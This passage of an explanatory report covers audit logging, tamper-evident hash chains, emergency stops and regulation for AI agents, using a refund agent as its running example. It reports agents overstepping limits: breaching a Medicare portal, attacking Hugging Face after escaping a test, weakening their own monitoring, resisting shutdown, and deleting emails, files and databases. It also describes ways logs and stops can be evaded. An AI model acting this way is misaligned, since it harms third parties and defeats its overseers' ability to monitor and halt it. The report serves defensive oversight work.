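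*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines audit detection latency as the time from a violation to its discovery. The paper treats it as a measure of how well auditing works, not as a precondition for auditing. That is reasonable for an investigator, but for the shop this delay largely determines the size of the loss.

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes software that compares an agent's plans and tool calls with its approved task while the agent works. In the paper's hospital example, an agent that should be summarising one patient's record starts querying the whole database, and the software stops it. The paper also proposes turning each incident into a new test. It has no results from a real deployment.

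A log can also show that a risk rating was too low. The shop may have lowered its agent's residual risk rating because a supervisor approves large refunds. If the log shows 400 approvals in a row, most of them within two seconds, the shop should give the approval gate less credit in that rating.

OWASP's contributors gave a low rank to untraceability, OWASP's term for a missing or unusable log. That is defensible for direct harm, since a missing log doesn't itself cause an error such as a wrong refund. But every other fault can continue for longer if nobody can see it.

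### What an entry needs

A useful log entry records the agent and the person it is acting for, the prompt and model version, the tool and its arguments, the result, any approval, and the time. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, if the shop requires approval for refunds above £50 but doesn't log approvals, the log can't show whether the agent complied, however many entries it has.

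The log should include refused requests too. Suppose the agent asks to refund £900, the software refuses, and the agent then pays twenty refunds of £45. A log of completed payments would contain only twenty ordinary refunds, with no sign that the agent had found a way around the refusal.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sketches a schema, or standard list of fields, for logging each step an agent takes. The table applies it to a £90 refund that the shop's supervisor approved. The last four rows add fields that the schema covers only indirectly or not at all.

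| What the entry records | Entry for the £90 refund |
|---|---|
| Run, conversation and step | run 7f3a, conversation 2216, step 6 |
| Step it followed from | step 5, the order lookup |
| Developer, operator, user and agent | software supplier; kitchen shop; customer 4471; refund-agent-02 |
| Set-up | hash of the list of model version, system prompt, tools and software |
| Full prompt at this step | hash of everything the model read |
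| Memory used | none |
| Tool results used | order 8830 (trusted); customer's photo report (untrusted) |
| Type of action | tool call |
| Content of the action | hash of "refund £90 on order 8830 to the original card" |
| Reversibility | costly to reverse |
| Who may authorise this type of action | supervisor, under the refund policy |
| Model's reasoning (optional) | hash, with the text stored separately |
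| Signature | code that ties the entry to the log |
| *Added:* result | payment company accepted; reference 55120 |
| *Added:* approval of this refund | supervisor J. Marsh, 14:02:41, with the text shown on the screen |
| *Added:* credential | single-use refund token 318 |
| *Added:* time of the action | 3 December 2026, 14:02:44 |

Several fields contain a hash instead of the text. Someone who has the original text can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed, but nobody can turn the hash back into the text. The shop therefore also has to store the prompts and arguments if it wants to know what the agent read.

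Chu presents the schema as an unvalidated proposal. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a working prototype that records more about approvals and results, including who approved an action and what the approval prompt showed them. After a bad refund, the shop could then tell whether the supervisor had ignored a warning or never received one.

Consistent fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check on a destructive command. A text search returned 79 entries, one of which was relevant, while a search by field returned only that entry. They wrote both the incident and the queries, so the advantage would probably be smaller in a real investigation.

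### Whose action it was

If the refund agent uses the manager's login, the payment company's log will show that the manager refunded £900 at 2:03 p.m., just as it would if the manager had done it in person. Better analysis can't tell the two cases apart, because the payment company never received the information that distinguishes them. The agent needs its own identity, which narrow credentials also require, and the log entry should name the person the agent was acting for.

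Even then, the agent that took the action may not be at fault. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent delegates a task to a second agent, which uses an outside company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. Only the second agent appears in the log. To trace responsibility further back, investigators need a record of each handover. The flight recorder provides this by adding to each delegated action a reference to the request in the first agent's log.

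Prompt injection is harder to attribute. The entry above shows that the agent had read an untrusted photo report, but not that the report caused the refund. The shop could investigate by rerunning that step 20 times with the report and 20 times without it. If the agent requested the refund in 18 of the 20 runs with the report and in none of the others, the report would be the likely cause. This test requires the full text, which is another reason to keep it. The test also works only while the same model is still available.

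Recovering this information afterwards is much less reliable than recording it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an investigator can work out which agent wrote which part. When they removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods they tested. The method also can't show whether an agent followed the rules.

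### Making changes to the log detectable

Suppose a customer says a shop never paid a £90 refund, and the shop produces a log entry showing that it did. The shop wrote and stored the entry, chose to show it and could have edited it, so the customer has little reason to accept it as proof, even if the shop is honest. Oswal and Cadeddu consider such records adequate for finding faults but inadequate for disputes.

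A hash chain makes edits easier to detect. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own content and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and H is the public function that computes the hash.

Suppose a log has five entries and someone changes entry 3 from £90 to £9. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that h₃, h₄ and h₅ no longer match the stored values, because h₃ depends on the changed entry and each later hash depends on the one before it.

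But anyone who holds the whole log can change an entry and recalculate h₃, h₄ and h₅, and the altered log will then look intact. To prevent this, someone else has to hold the latest hash. The shop could email it to its accountant every evening. If the shop later altered an entry from before that email, the recalculated hash would differ from the accountant's copy. The accountant can compare the hashes without routinely seeing any customer's details.

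Digitally signed logs still need an outside copy. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both the records and the signing system could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone with an earlier export could then prove the change.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them, but missed those at the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The attacks evidently left later hashes unchanged, so the 90% detection rate doesn't apply to an insider who recalculates them. The chain alone also failed to detect any forks, in which someone keeps two consistent versions of a log and shows them to different people. Comparing the versions with externally stored hashes exposed every fork.

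Their system publishes the outside hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. They think this is worth doing when the parties can't agree in advance on someone to hold the hashes. The shop doesn't need a blockchain because its accountant can hold them.

A hash chain can't guarantee that a log entry is true or reveal an action that nobody recorded. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) claims that its design rules out unusable logs because every decision automatically produces evidence, but that can only apply to decisions that pass through the system. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more careful and list actions that bypass the recorder as a basic limitation of their own design.

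The shop can check for missing entries by comparing its log with the payment company's statement. A refund that appears on the statement but not in the log must have either bypassed the recorder or had its entry deleted. The check doesn't depend on the agent, and it works even if the shop's logging software failed.

### Keeping the log away from the agent

In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. An agent that can edit or switch off its log can hide a mistake, intentionally or not. In the cyber agencies' software-update example, the agent deleted the firewall logs because an insider asked it to and its permissions allowed it.

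The harness or a separate gateway should therefore write the entries and send them immediately to storage the agent's credentials can't open. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) takes a similar approach in its tests. It collects tool calls, file access and messages through channels the agents can't manipulate, and compares snapshots of the environment taken before and after each run. If an agent deleted a database but reported tidying it, the snapshots would show the deletion.

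The shop also has to decide what the agent does when the log storage fails. Carrying on would leave its actions unrecorded, but stopping would close the service desk over a minor storage fault. A sensible compromise would be to allow order lookups but hold all refunds until logging works again.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal belongs to the government agency Services Australia. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the response through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released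 to the Australian parliament.

| Stage | Date in Australia | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Services Australia's security staff find the email | 11 September | almost 36 hours |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | four days |

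The delay was in both detection and reporting. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI found the breach, and at least 29 more before it told the agency. Within the Australian government, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator didn't hear until nine days after the email.

OpenAI evidently had enough records to reconstruct much of what happened. According to its email, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. But OpenAI found the breach only when it later reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the review followed a separate July incident involving Hugging Face,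 a site that hosts AI models.

Better logs might have shortened the investigation after 12 August, but OpenAI seems to have chosen much of the 29-day reporting delay. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI wanted to send a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response.

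A later case supports this distinction. OpenAI's agents had also accessed non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI discovered the access on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review. Reporting had become much faster, but detection still took at least 91 days. OpenAI later disclosed two more incidents that it rated critical, and Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that these also took months to come to light.

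The Medicare case also shows the problem with relying on a record kept by the party it concerns. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. This may well be true, but OpenAI was reporting on its own agent. Services Australia's tests confirmed that the vulnerability existed, but did not show what the agent had read. The portal's server logs would be a more independent check of that.

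### Privacy, volume and the cost of reading

Recording an action takes little time or storage. Nian and colleagues report that one system for checking and recording tool calls added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The flight recorder's entries take up 512 bytes each, so at 400 tool calls a day the shop would produce about 75 megabytes of entries a year. If it also stored 80 kilobytes of text for every call, it would need about 12 gigabytes a year.

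The expense is in reading the logs. At 15 seconds an entry, someone at the shop would need 100 minutes a day to read all 400. Bot Mutiny puts the cost of reviewing OpenAI's 50 petabytes of records at more than $500,000 a day, or over $15 million a month.

Reading a sample takes less work but finds faults slowly. If a fault affects 1% of tool calls and someone reads 20 random entries a day, they will need 15 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, and they might not recognise it. The shop should leave simple checks to software, such as whether every large refund has an approval and whether the hourly total looks normal. Staff could then read the entries that the software flags, plus a small random sample to find problems that nobody wrote a rule for.

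An agent can also flood its own log. Oswal and Cadeddu note that a person who gets a refusal reads the message and stops, but an agent may keep retrying. For actions that nobody has defined yet, their system keeps one row per type of action instead of one per attempt. It records the names of the fields the agent filled in but not the values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

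That precaution reflects a wider conflict between privacy and investigation. A complete log of the refund agent's work would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, which would make it worth stealing. But a log without these details might be useless when a customer disputes a refund. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the hashes in the main log and encrypt the full content separately, with a different key for each entry. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can then receive only those three keys. To permanently erase an entry, the shop would also have to destroy or replace the higher-level key that the entry's key is derived from.

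Hashing alone doesn't always protect privacy. If the shop stored a plain hash of a customer's phone number, a thief could hash every possible number until one matched.

### The model's own account of its reasons

Researchers disagree about whether to log a model's reasoning. Khan and colleagues would record its goals, plans and confidence, so that a monitor can notice a change of direction before the agent acts. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave the reasoning out because it varies between models and versions, it may contain private information, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

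Reasoning recorded at the time can reveal what a log of actions misses. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, Claude's reasoning showed that it had recognised the user's manipulation when it requested secret credentials, which the tool call alone would not have shown. But recorded reasoning can also mislead, as Axios's sources said happened with some unreleased models.

An explanation that an agent generates afterwards, as the Replit and PocketOS agents did, is weaker evidence still. The model can read the record of what it did, so its explanation may fit the facts without accurately describing why it acted.

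The shop should therefore treat a model's reasoning as a lead to investigate. If the agent wrote that the customer had returned two kettles, staff can check the returns shelf. They should use the order, the tool call and the payment to decide whether the refund was wrong, and record the agent's explanation as a claim.

### How to test whether logging reduces harm

The studies of logging measure speed, storage, tampering and searches, but not whether organisations with better logs suffer less harm. Comparing incident counts would be misleading, since incidents go unrecorded when logs are missing.

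Planting faults would give a fairer test. Researchers could run copies of the refund agent with payments disabled, introduce a fault at a random time, and randomly assign each run to one of two groups. In one group, staff would have a complete log but look at it only after a simulated complaint. In the other, software would also check the log continuously and alert staff. The researchers would measure the time until somebody stopped the agent, the value of the wrong refunds by then, and the number of false alarms.

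Such a trial could be small. If alerts doubled the rate at which staff found faults, about 33 planted faults in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual test for comparing waiting times. Running the trial for several months would be better than for a day, since staff may start ignoring alerts as they do approval prompts.

To test reconstruction and attribution, researchers could plant faults, give investigators either a full log or one with certain fields missing, and ask what happened and who was responsible. The researchers could then check the answers against the faults they planted. This would show which fields are worth the cost and the loss of privacy.

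It takes longer to establish whether logs prevent future harm. After each real incident, an organisation could record whether it changed a control and whether the same fault happened again. It should count repeats from customer complaints and the payment company's statements as well as from its own log, so that it doesn't mistake better logging for more harm. If the same faults recurred at the same rate, the log would be helping the organisation explain its losses but not reduce them.

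## Whether an emergency stop can work in time

An alert about unusual refund totals saves the kitchen shop money only if a person or software can then stop the agent. Stops seem to be rare. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, agents mostly lacked the technical means for one. The 80% figure probably overstates how rare stops are, because an agent stopped in time may never cause an incident to report.

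### What has to stop

Suppose the shop's manager notices at 2 p.m. that the agent is refunding customers who have returned nothing. Stopping it takes five steps:

1. **Halt the loop.** The harness sends nothing more to the model and starts no more tool calls.
2. **Cancel queued calls.** These include retries and any approval request still on the supervisor's screen. Otherwise the supervisor could approve a refund at 2:10 and release the money.
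3. **Stop sub-agents.** The agent may have started others to do part of its work.
4. **Revoke credentials.** The payment company then rejects requests from any copy of the agent that the manager has missed.
5. **Bring half-finished work to a safe state.** Somebody has to find out which refunds went through and correct the orders to match.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a stop as a race against tools, retries, approval requests and helper agents. If the harness checks for a stop only once per step, a tool can start just after the check. Checking before every tool call and every request to the model closes that gap. Even so, one of the paper's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and the cause is still unknown.

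*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found the same problem in popular frameworks, the ready-made kits from which developers build harnesses. In some of the six it tested, a tool that was already running could finish its work after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. Five of the six can ask for approval before an action, and in all five, pausing one action did not stop another that the agent had started in the same step. At the shop, if the agent requested a £900 refund and an email promising the money in the same step, the email could go out while the supervisor was still deciding on the refund.

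Khan's main tests used no language model, so they show that the gap exists but not how often agents encounter it. When real models controlled the software, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through during a pause. On the more natural customer-service tasks of τ-bench, the models made their changes one at a time, and the gap did not appear. Khan's remedy is a separate program that checks every action before it runs and refuses any from a cancelled run. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't block an action that doesn't go through it.

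### Why the fastest stop may not be the safest

Engineers who build machines have faced this problem for much longer. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts the power. Category 2 also makes a controlled stop but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risks.

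A heavy spinning drum may coast for minutes after its power is cut, whereas its motor could have braked it in seconds, so cutting the power is not always the safest way to stop a machine. Perez makes a similar point about escalators, where a sudden stop can injure riders, and contrasts them with process plants, which need to shut down in sequence.

The categories carry over to agents fairly well:

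| Machine stop | Equivalent for an agent | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | kill the program and revoke its credentials at once | work stops halfway, such as a refund that the shop has paid but not recorded |
| Category 1 | start nothing new, finish or reverse the current step, then revoke the credentials | harm continues for a little longer |
| Category 2 | pause the agent and leave its credentials valid | another copy of the agent, or a thief, can still use the key |

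If the agent is sending customers' addresses to a stranger, the shop should use an immediate stop, because leaking more addresses is worse than leaving untidy records. If the agent is moving orders from an old database to a new one and has started to misfile them, an immediate stop might leave some orders in neither database. A controlled stop would be better, provided that ordinary software, rather than the model that caused the trouble, winds down the work. It also needs a time limit, after which the software kills the agent even if the work is unfinished.

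The shop can avoid much of this dilemma by splitting the work into small units that either complete or change nothing. An immediate stop then loses at most one unit of work. Databases already handle changes to their own records this way, but they cannot reverse a payment or recall an email.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The costliest example of a late stop involved ordinary trading software, not a language model, at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

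In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician missed one server. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg should have stopped after filling a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest.

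On 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold unintentionally. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw large positions building up in one account, but their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Technology staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where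 it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC named several missing controls:

- Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation.
- No software compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.
- Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.
- No firm-wide capital limit could automatically block new orders.
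- Staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The last of these probably accounts for much of the 45 minutes, since staff without such guidance tend to try to repair a system before they cut it off. But an automatic limit would have worked much faster than any instruction. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have tripped in the first second.

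Knight had also suffered a smaller loss, of nearly $7.5 million, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

Staff at Knight took too long to work out what was wrong. In the OpenClaw case of February 2026, the owner saw the problem as it happened but couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

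Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks. On 23 February she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The real inbox was much larger. Yue said the agent lost her instruction when the software shortened its context, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). The agent then began deleting emails.

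Yue's messages telling the agent to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes a screenshot in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails. All of these accounts ultimately rely on Yue's own posts.

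PC Gamer quotes another user, who told Yue that the single word "stop" aborts whatever OpenClaw is doing, and that she would have to repeat it if several tasks were queued. Yue first wrote "do not do that", then tried variations on "stop", but never the word alone. If the other user is right, the software recognised one exact word and passed every other message to the model as conversation. The shop's stop should be a button outside the chat, so that an owner in a panic doesn't have to guess the right word, and it should work from wherever the person on duty is likely to be.

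A message telling the model to stop is only a request. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) sets up a test of how well such a request works by adding a halt notice to the output of a command the agent has just run and counting the commands it runs afterwards. Even a good result wouldn't make the notice an emergency stop, because it arrives by the same route as a prompt injection. An agent that resists injections well might ignore the notice, and one that obeys it might let a stranger shut it down.

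Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. The usual response is that a stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation. Killing the process and revoking the key from outside work equally well whether the agent has lost an instruction or is avoiding shutdown, as long as it can't reach the controls or start a copy elsewhere.

### How much a person can save

The harm an agent does before it stops is roughly:

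harm = rate × (time to notice + time to reach the stop + time for the stop to take effect)

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so the report is hard to verify. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found. This also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files, and the developer could not recover it.

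The average rate was about 466 files a second. If the agent worked at an even pace, the loss would depend on the response time as follows:

| Time until the deletion stops | Files lost |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | about 2,300 |
| 30 seconds | about 14,000 |
| 60 seconds | about 28,000 |
| 103 seconds | all 48,000 |

Thirty seconds would be a very good response time for someone who had to notice the deletion, understand it and find the right key to press, but about 14,000 files would still have been lost. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have done much to stop it.

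The type of stop matters here too. The deletion came from a clean-up script that the agent had written, according to the French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. A harness treats a running script as one tool call, however many files it deletes, so a stop that only prevented the next call would not have saved any files. An effective stop would have had to end the script and any other program it had started.

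A manual stop is much more useful when harm builds up slowly, so a rate limit helps by giving a person time to act. Suppose the payment company accepts at most two refunds a minute from the agent, each of up to £50. If the manager takes ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, the shop can lose no more than £1,000. With only the hourly cap of 100 refunds, the agent could pay out the whole £5,000 in the first minute.

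Even with enough time, the person has to be willing to press the button. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. An assistant in a busy shop may also hesitate, afraid of angering customers or the manager. The shop should decide in advance who may stop the agent, and tell those staff that it won't blame anyone for an honest false alarm.

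A manual stop can thus limit repeated harm that somebody notices while it is still small. It can't undo a single irreversible action, stop a script that finishes before anyone can react, or help with a fault that nobody has noticed.

### Triggers that don't wait for a person

Software can stop an agent without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. A spending cap halts the agent when it has used up its budget, and a rate limit slows or refuses actions that come too quickly. A circuit breaker blocks some or all of the agent's actions when a measurement passes a threshold, such as five failed payments in a row. Those actions should stay blocked until somebody has looked into the cause.

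The choice of what to measure matters as much as the threshold. Under a limit on tool calls, the 48,000-file script would have counted as one call. A limit of 100 deleted files, enforced by the storage software, would have triggered the stop after about a fifth of a second.

Spending caps are the simplest trigger, and they catch agents that have got stuck. *SPOQ* (2026) describes a runaway agent that used about $15 of model time before anyone noticed, and estimates that uncontrolled failures among ten or more agents could cost over $100 an hour. It recommends a warning at 80% of the limit, a slowdown at 90% and a halt at 100%. But a cap on model fees does little to limit other harm, since the refund agent could give away thousands of pounds while using a few pence of computing.

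Every trigger also produces false alarms. Suppose the shop's circuit breaker checks the refund total every hour, eight hours a day, all year, for a total of 2,920 checks. If it wrongly trips in 1% of ordinary hours, the shop will have about 29 false stops a year. If there are also two real faults and it catches both, only about one stop in sixteen will be due to a real fault, and staff may learn to restart the agent without checking for one.

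Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let real faults run for longer. It would be better to make each false alarm less disruptive. The breaker could block refunds but leave order lookups running, so customers would wait a little longer for their money but could still get answers. The shop also needs a higher threshold after Christmas, when a surge in refunds is normal.

A spending cap can also hold back legitimate work before the cap is reached. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 budget overruns, tests a strict method that reserves money for an agent's work before the work starts. When the cost depended on information that wasn't available in advance, the method typically reserved 6.2 times too much. It never overspent, but other agents couldn't use the money while it was reserved.

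Developers can check for endless loops before an agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scanner that does this by reading the agent's code. In six cases it raised a false alarm because it didn't recognise a limit that the developers had set indirectly, and it missed seven dangerous loops that the researchers confirmed. A scan is therefore useful alongside a cap but can't replace one.

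### When agents start or depend on other agents

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents it has started. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running, unseen and ungoverned, after somebody terminates their supervisor. The first remedy they propose is recursive shutdown, in which each agent passes the stop signal to its sub-agents.

A stop signal that passes from agent to agent reaches all of them only if every link works. Suppose an agent starts five sub-agents and each of these starts five more, for a total of 30. If each link passes on the signal 95% of the time, about 27 will stop and three will carry on. It would be safer for the harness to keep its own list of all the agents and stop each one directly. Reid and colleagues also recommend a time limit on each agent, and caps on how many sub-agents can run at once and how much they can use. These limits work even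 on an agent that everyone has forgotten.

Sometimes someone other than the agents' operator has to stop them. In July 2026, around 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A company that receives requests from agents therefore needs its own way to cut them off.

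An agent's mistakes can also keep causing problems after it is stopped. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Stopping o3 on the first day would not have removed the file.

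In a cascade, one agent's error becomes the next agent's input. At the shop, the refund agent might wrongly record 200 kettles as returned. The stock agent would then cancel the next delivery, and the website's agent would offer kettles that the shop doesn't have. To contain the fault, the shop has to stop the refund agent, hold the work of any agent that has used its records, and correct those records before restarting anything. It can do this only if each record names the agent that created it.

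Stopping an agent can cause problems for other agents that depend on it. If the stock agent gets no reply from the refund agent, it may keep retrying or proceed as if there were no returns that day. Each agent needs a safe default for when another is unavailable, usually to wait and tell a person.

When agents belong to different companies, no single owner can halt them all. Reid and colleagues suggest that whoever runs the shared marketplace should have circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, that slow and then pause all the agents. They also suggest delays between an agent's decision and its effect, to give people time to intervene. They would keep the trigger points secret for resources that the agents share, because an agent could otherwise stay just below them.

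### How to drill a stop

An emergency stop that looks ready may not work. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending limits for agents, reports that its own system failed to enforce such a limit, although everything an operator could inspect was correct. The fault was found by asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement. If no test would fail, the tests aren't checking the stop.

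The shop could start by testing stops on a copy of its agent with payments disabled. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends stopping an agent at every phase, including while the model is writing, while an approval request is open, in the middle of a tool call and during the wait before a retry. Race conditions don't show up every time, so it repeats the tests thirty times in the phases most prone to them. Thirty repeats give about a 96% chance of catching a fault that appears in one stop in ten, but only a 26% chance for one that appears in one stop in a hundred.

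After each stop, the shop should check that no new tool call or model request has started, that no process or sub-agent is still running, and that the payment company refuses the old key. It should also check for half-finished orders. AIVSS has no separate factor for an emergency stop, and an assessor who wants to credit the stop in a risk rating could reasonably ask for these results first.

These tests cover only the last term of the formula, the time for the stop to take effect. To measure the other two, the manager could plant a fault without warning, perhaps on a Sunday evening when the person who set up the agent is away, and record how long staff take to notice it and then to trigger the stop. If they need nine minutes to notice the fault, four to find the instructions and two seconds to stop the agent, faster software would save almost no time. The shop could save more by improving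 the alert and keeping the instructions beside the till.

Organisations should record the same three times for every real stop, along with the loss up to the stop, the reason for it and whether it was a false alarm. They should include the stops that worked, which incident databases mostly miss. With enough records, researchers could compare the losses after manual and automatic stops for similar faults, and see how many false alarms each organisation accepted to get its result.

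## Whether the law should require these controls

Practicing an emergency stop takes the kitchen shop an evening, and keeping a better log costs it money. Whether the law should require either depends partly on who is harmed if the shop doesn't do it.

### Who pays for a missing control

The shop already has a strong reason to cap its agent's refunds, because it loses the money itself. It has less reason to protect customers' addresses, since most of the harm from a leak falls on the customers. Economists call this kind of cost to others a negative externality. Chu argues in an April 2026 survey of agent security that this problem leads the market to supply too few agent controls in general. Operators pay for the controls, while users and outsiders bear the harm when they are missing. Chu compares this to the software industry before companies listed the components in their products, and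 argues that such problems have historically needed regulation.

The argument fits incidents that harm others much better than those that harm only the agent's operator. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, car-rental companies had to reconstruct their bookings. Services Australia had never agreed to deal with the OpenAI agent that broke into its portal. By contrast, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Whoever runs such a machine pays for its mistakes, so they already have a reason to prevent them without a law.

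A law could also make operators pay for the harm without specifying which controls to use. California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars developers and users from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Forkast's *What is agent compliance*. Liability would give the shop a financial reason to protect addresses. But a small company may not be able to pay, and an injured customer still has to prove what the agent did, which is difficult without a usable log. Liability would therefore work better alongside a duty to keep records.

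### The case for leaving it to guidance

Methods for controlling agents change quickly. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, says that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with" and that freezing rules in place won't work. Freedman would rather have independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But the press release supports a US bill, so Freedman objects to fixed rules, not to legislation in general.

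Writing a specific method into law too early is risky. In 2025, for example, lawmakers might reasonably have required a person to approve every command an agent runs. Anthropic's August 2026 test suggests that such a law would have required a weaker check than the permission classifier.

Rules may also reward paperwork over actual oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that teams asked to show human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. It recommends instead a named reviewer, a description of what that person may decide and what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. Voluntary guidance has the same problem, since an organisation can adopt a framework on paper and nobody will check.

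Organisations already have advice on these controls. Besides the guidance from the cyber agencies and Singapore's government, a companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists least privilege, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for agents. It is harder to know how many organisations follow such advice voluntarily.

### How common the controls are

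*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, with 45 facts about each taken from public material. Developers had four weeks to correct them, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

| Control | What the Index found among the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Approval | 3 command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as file edits; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments |
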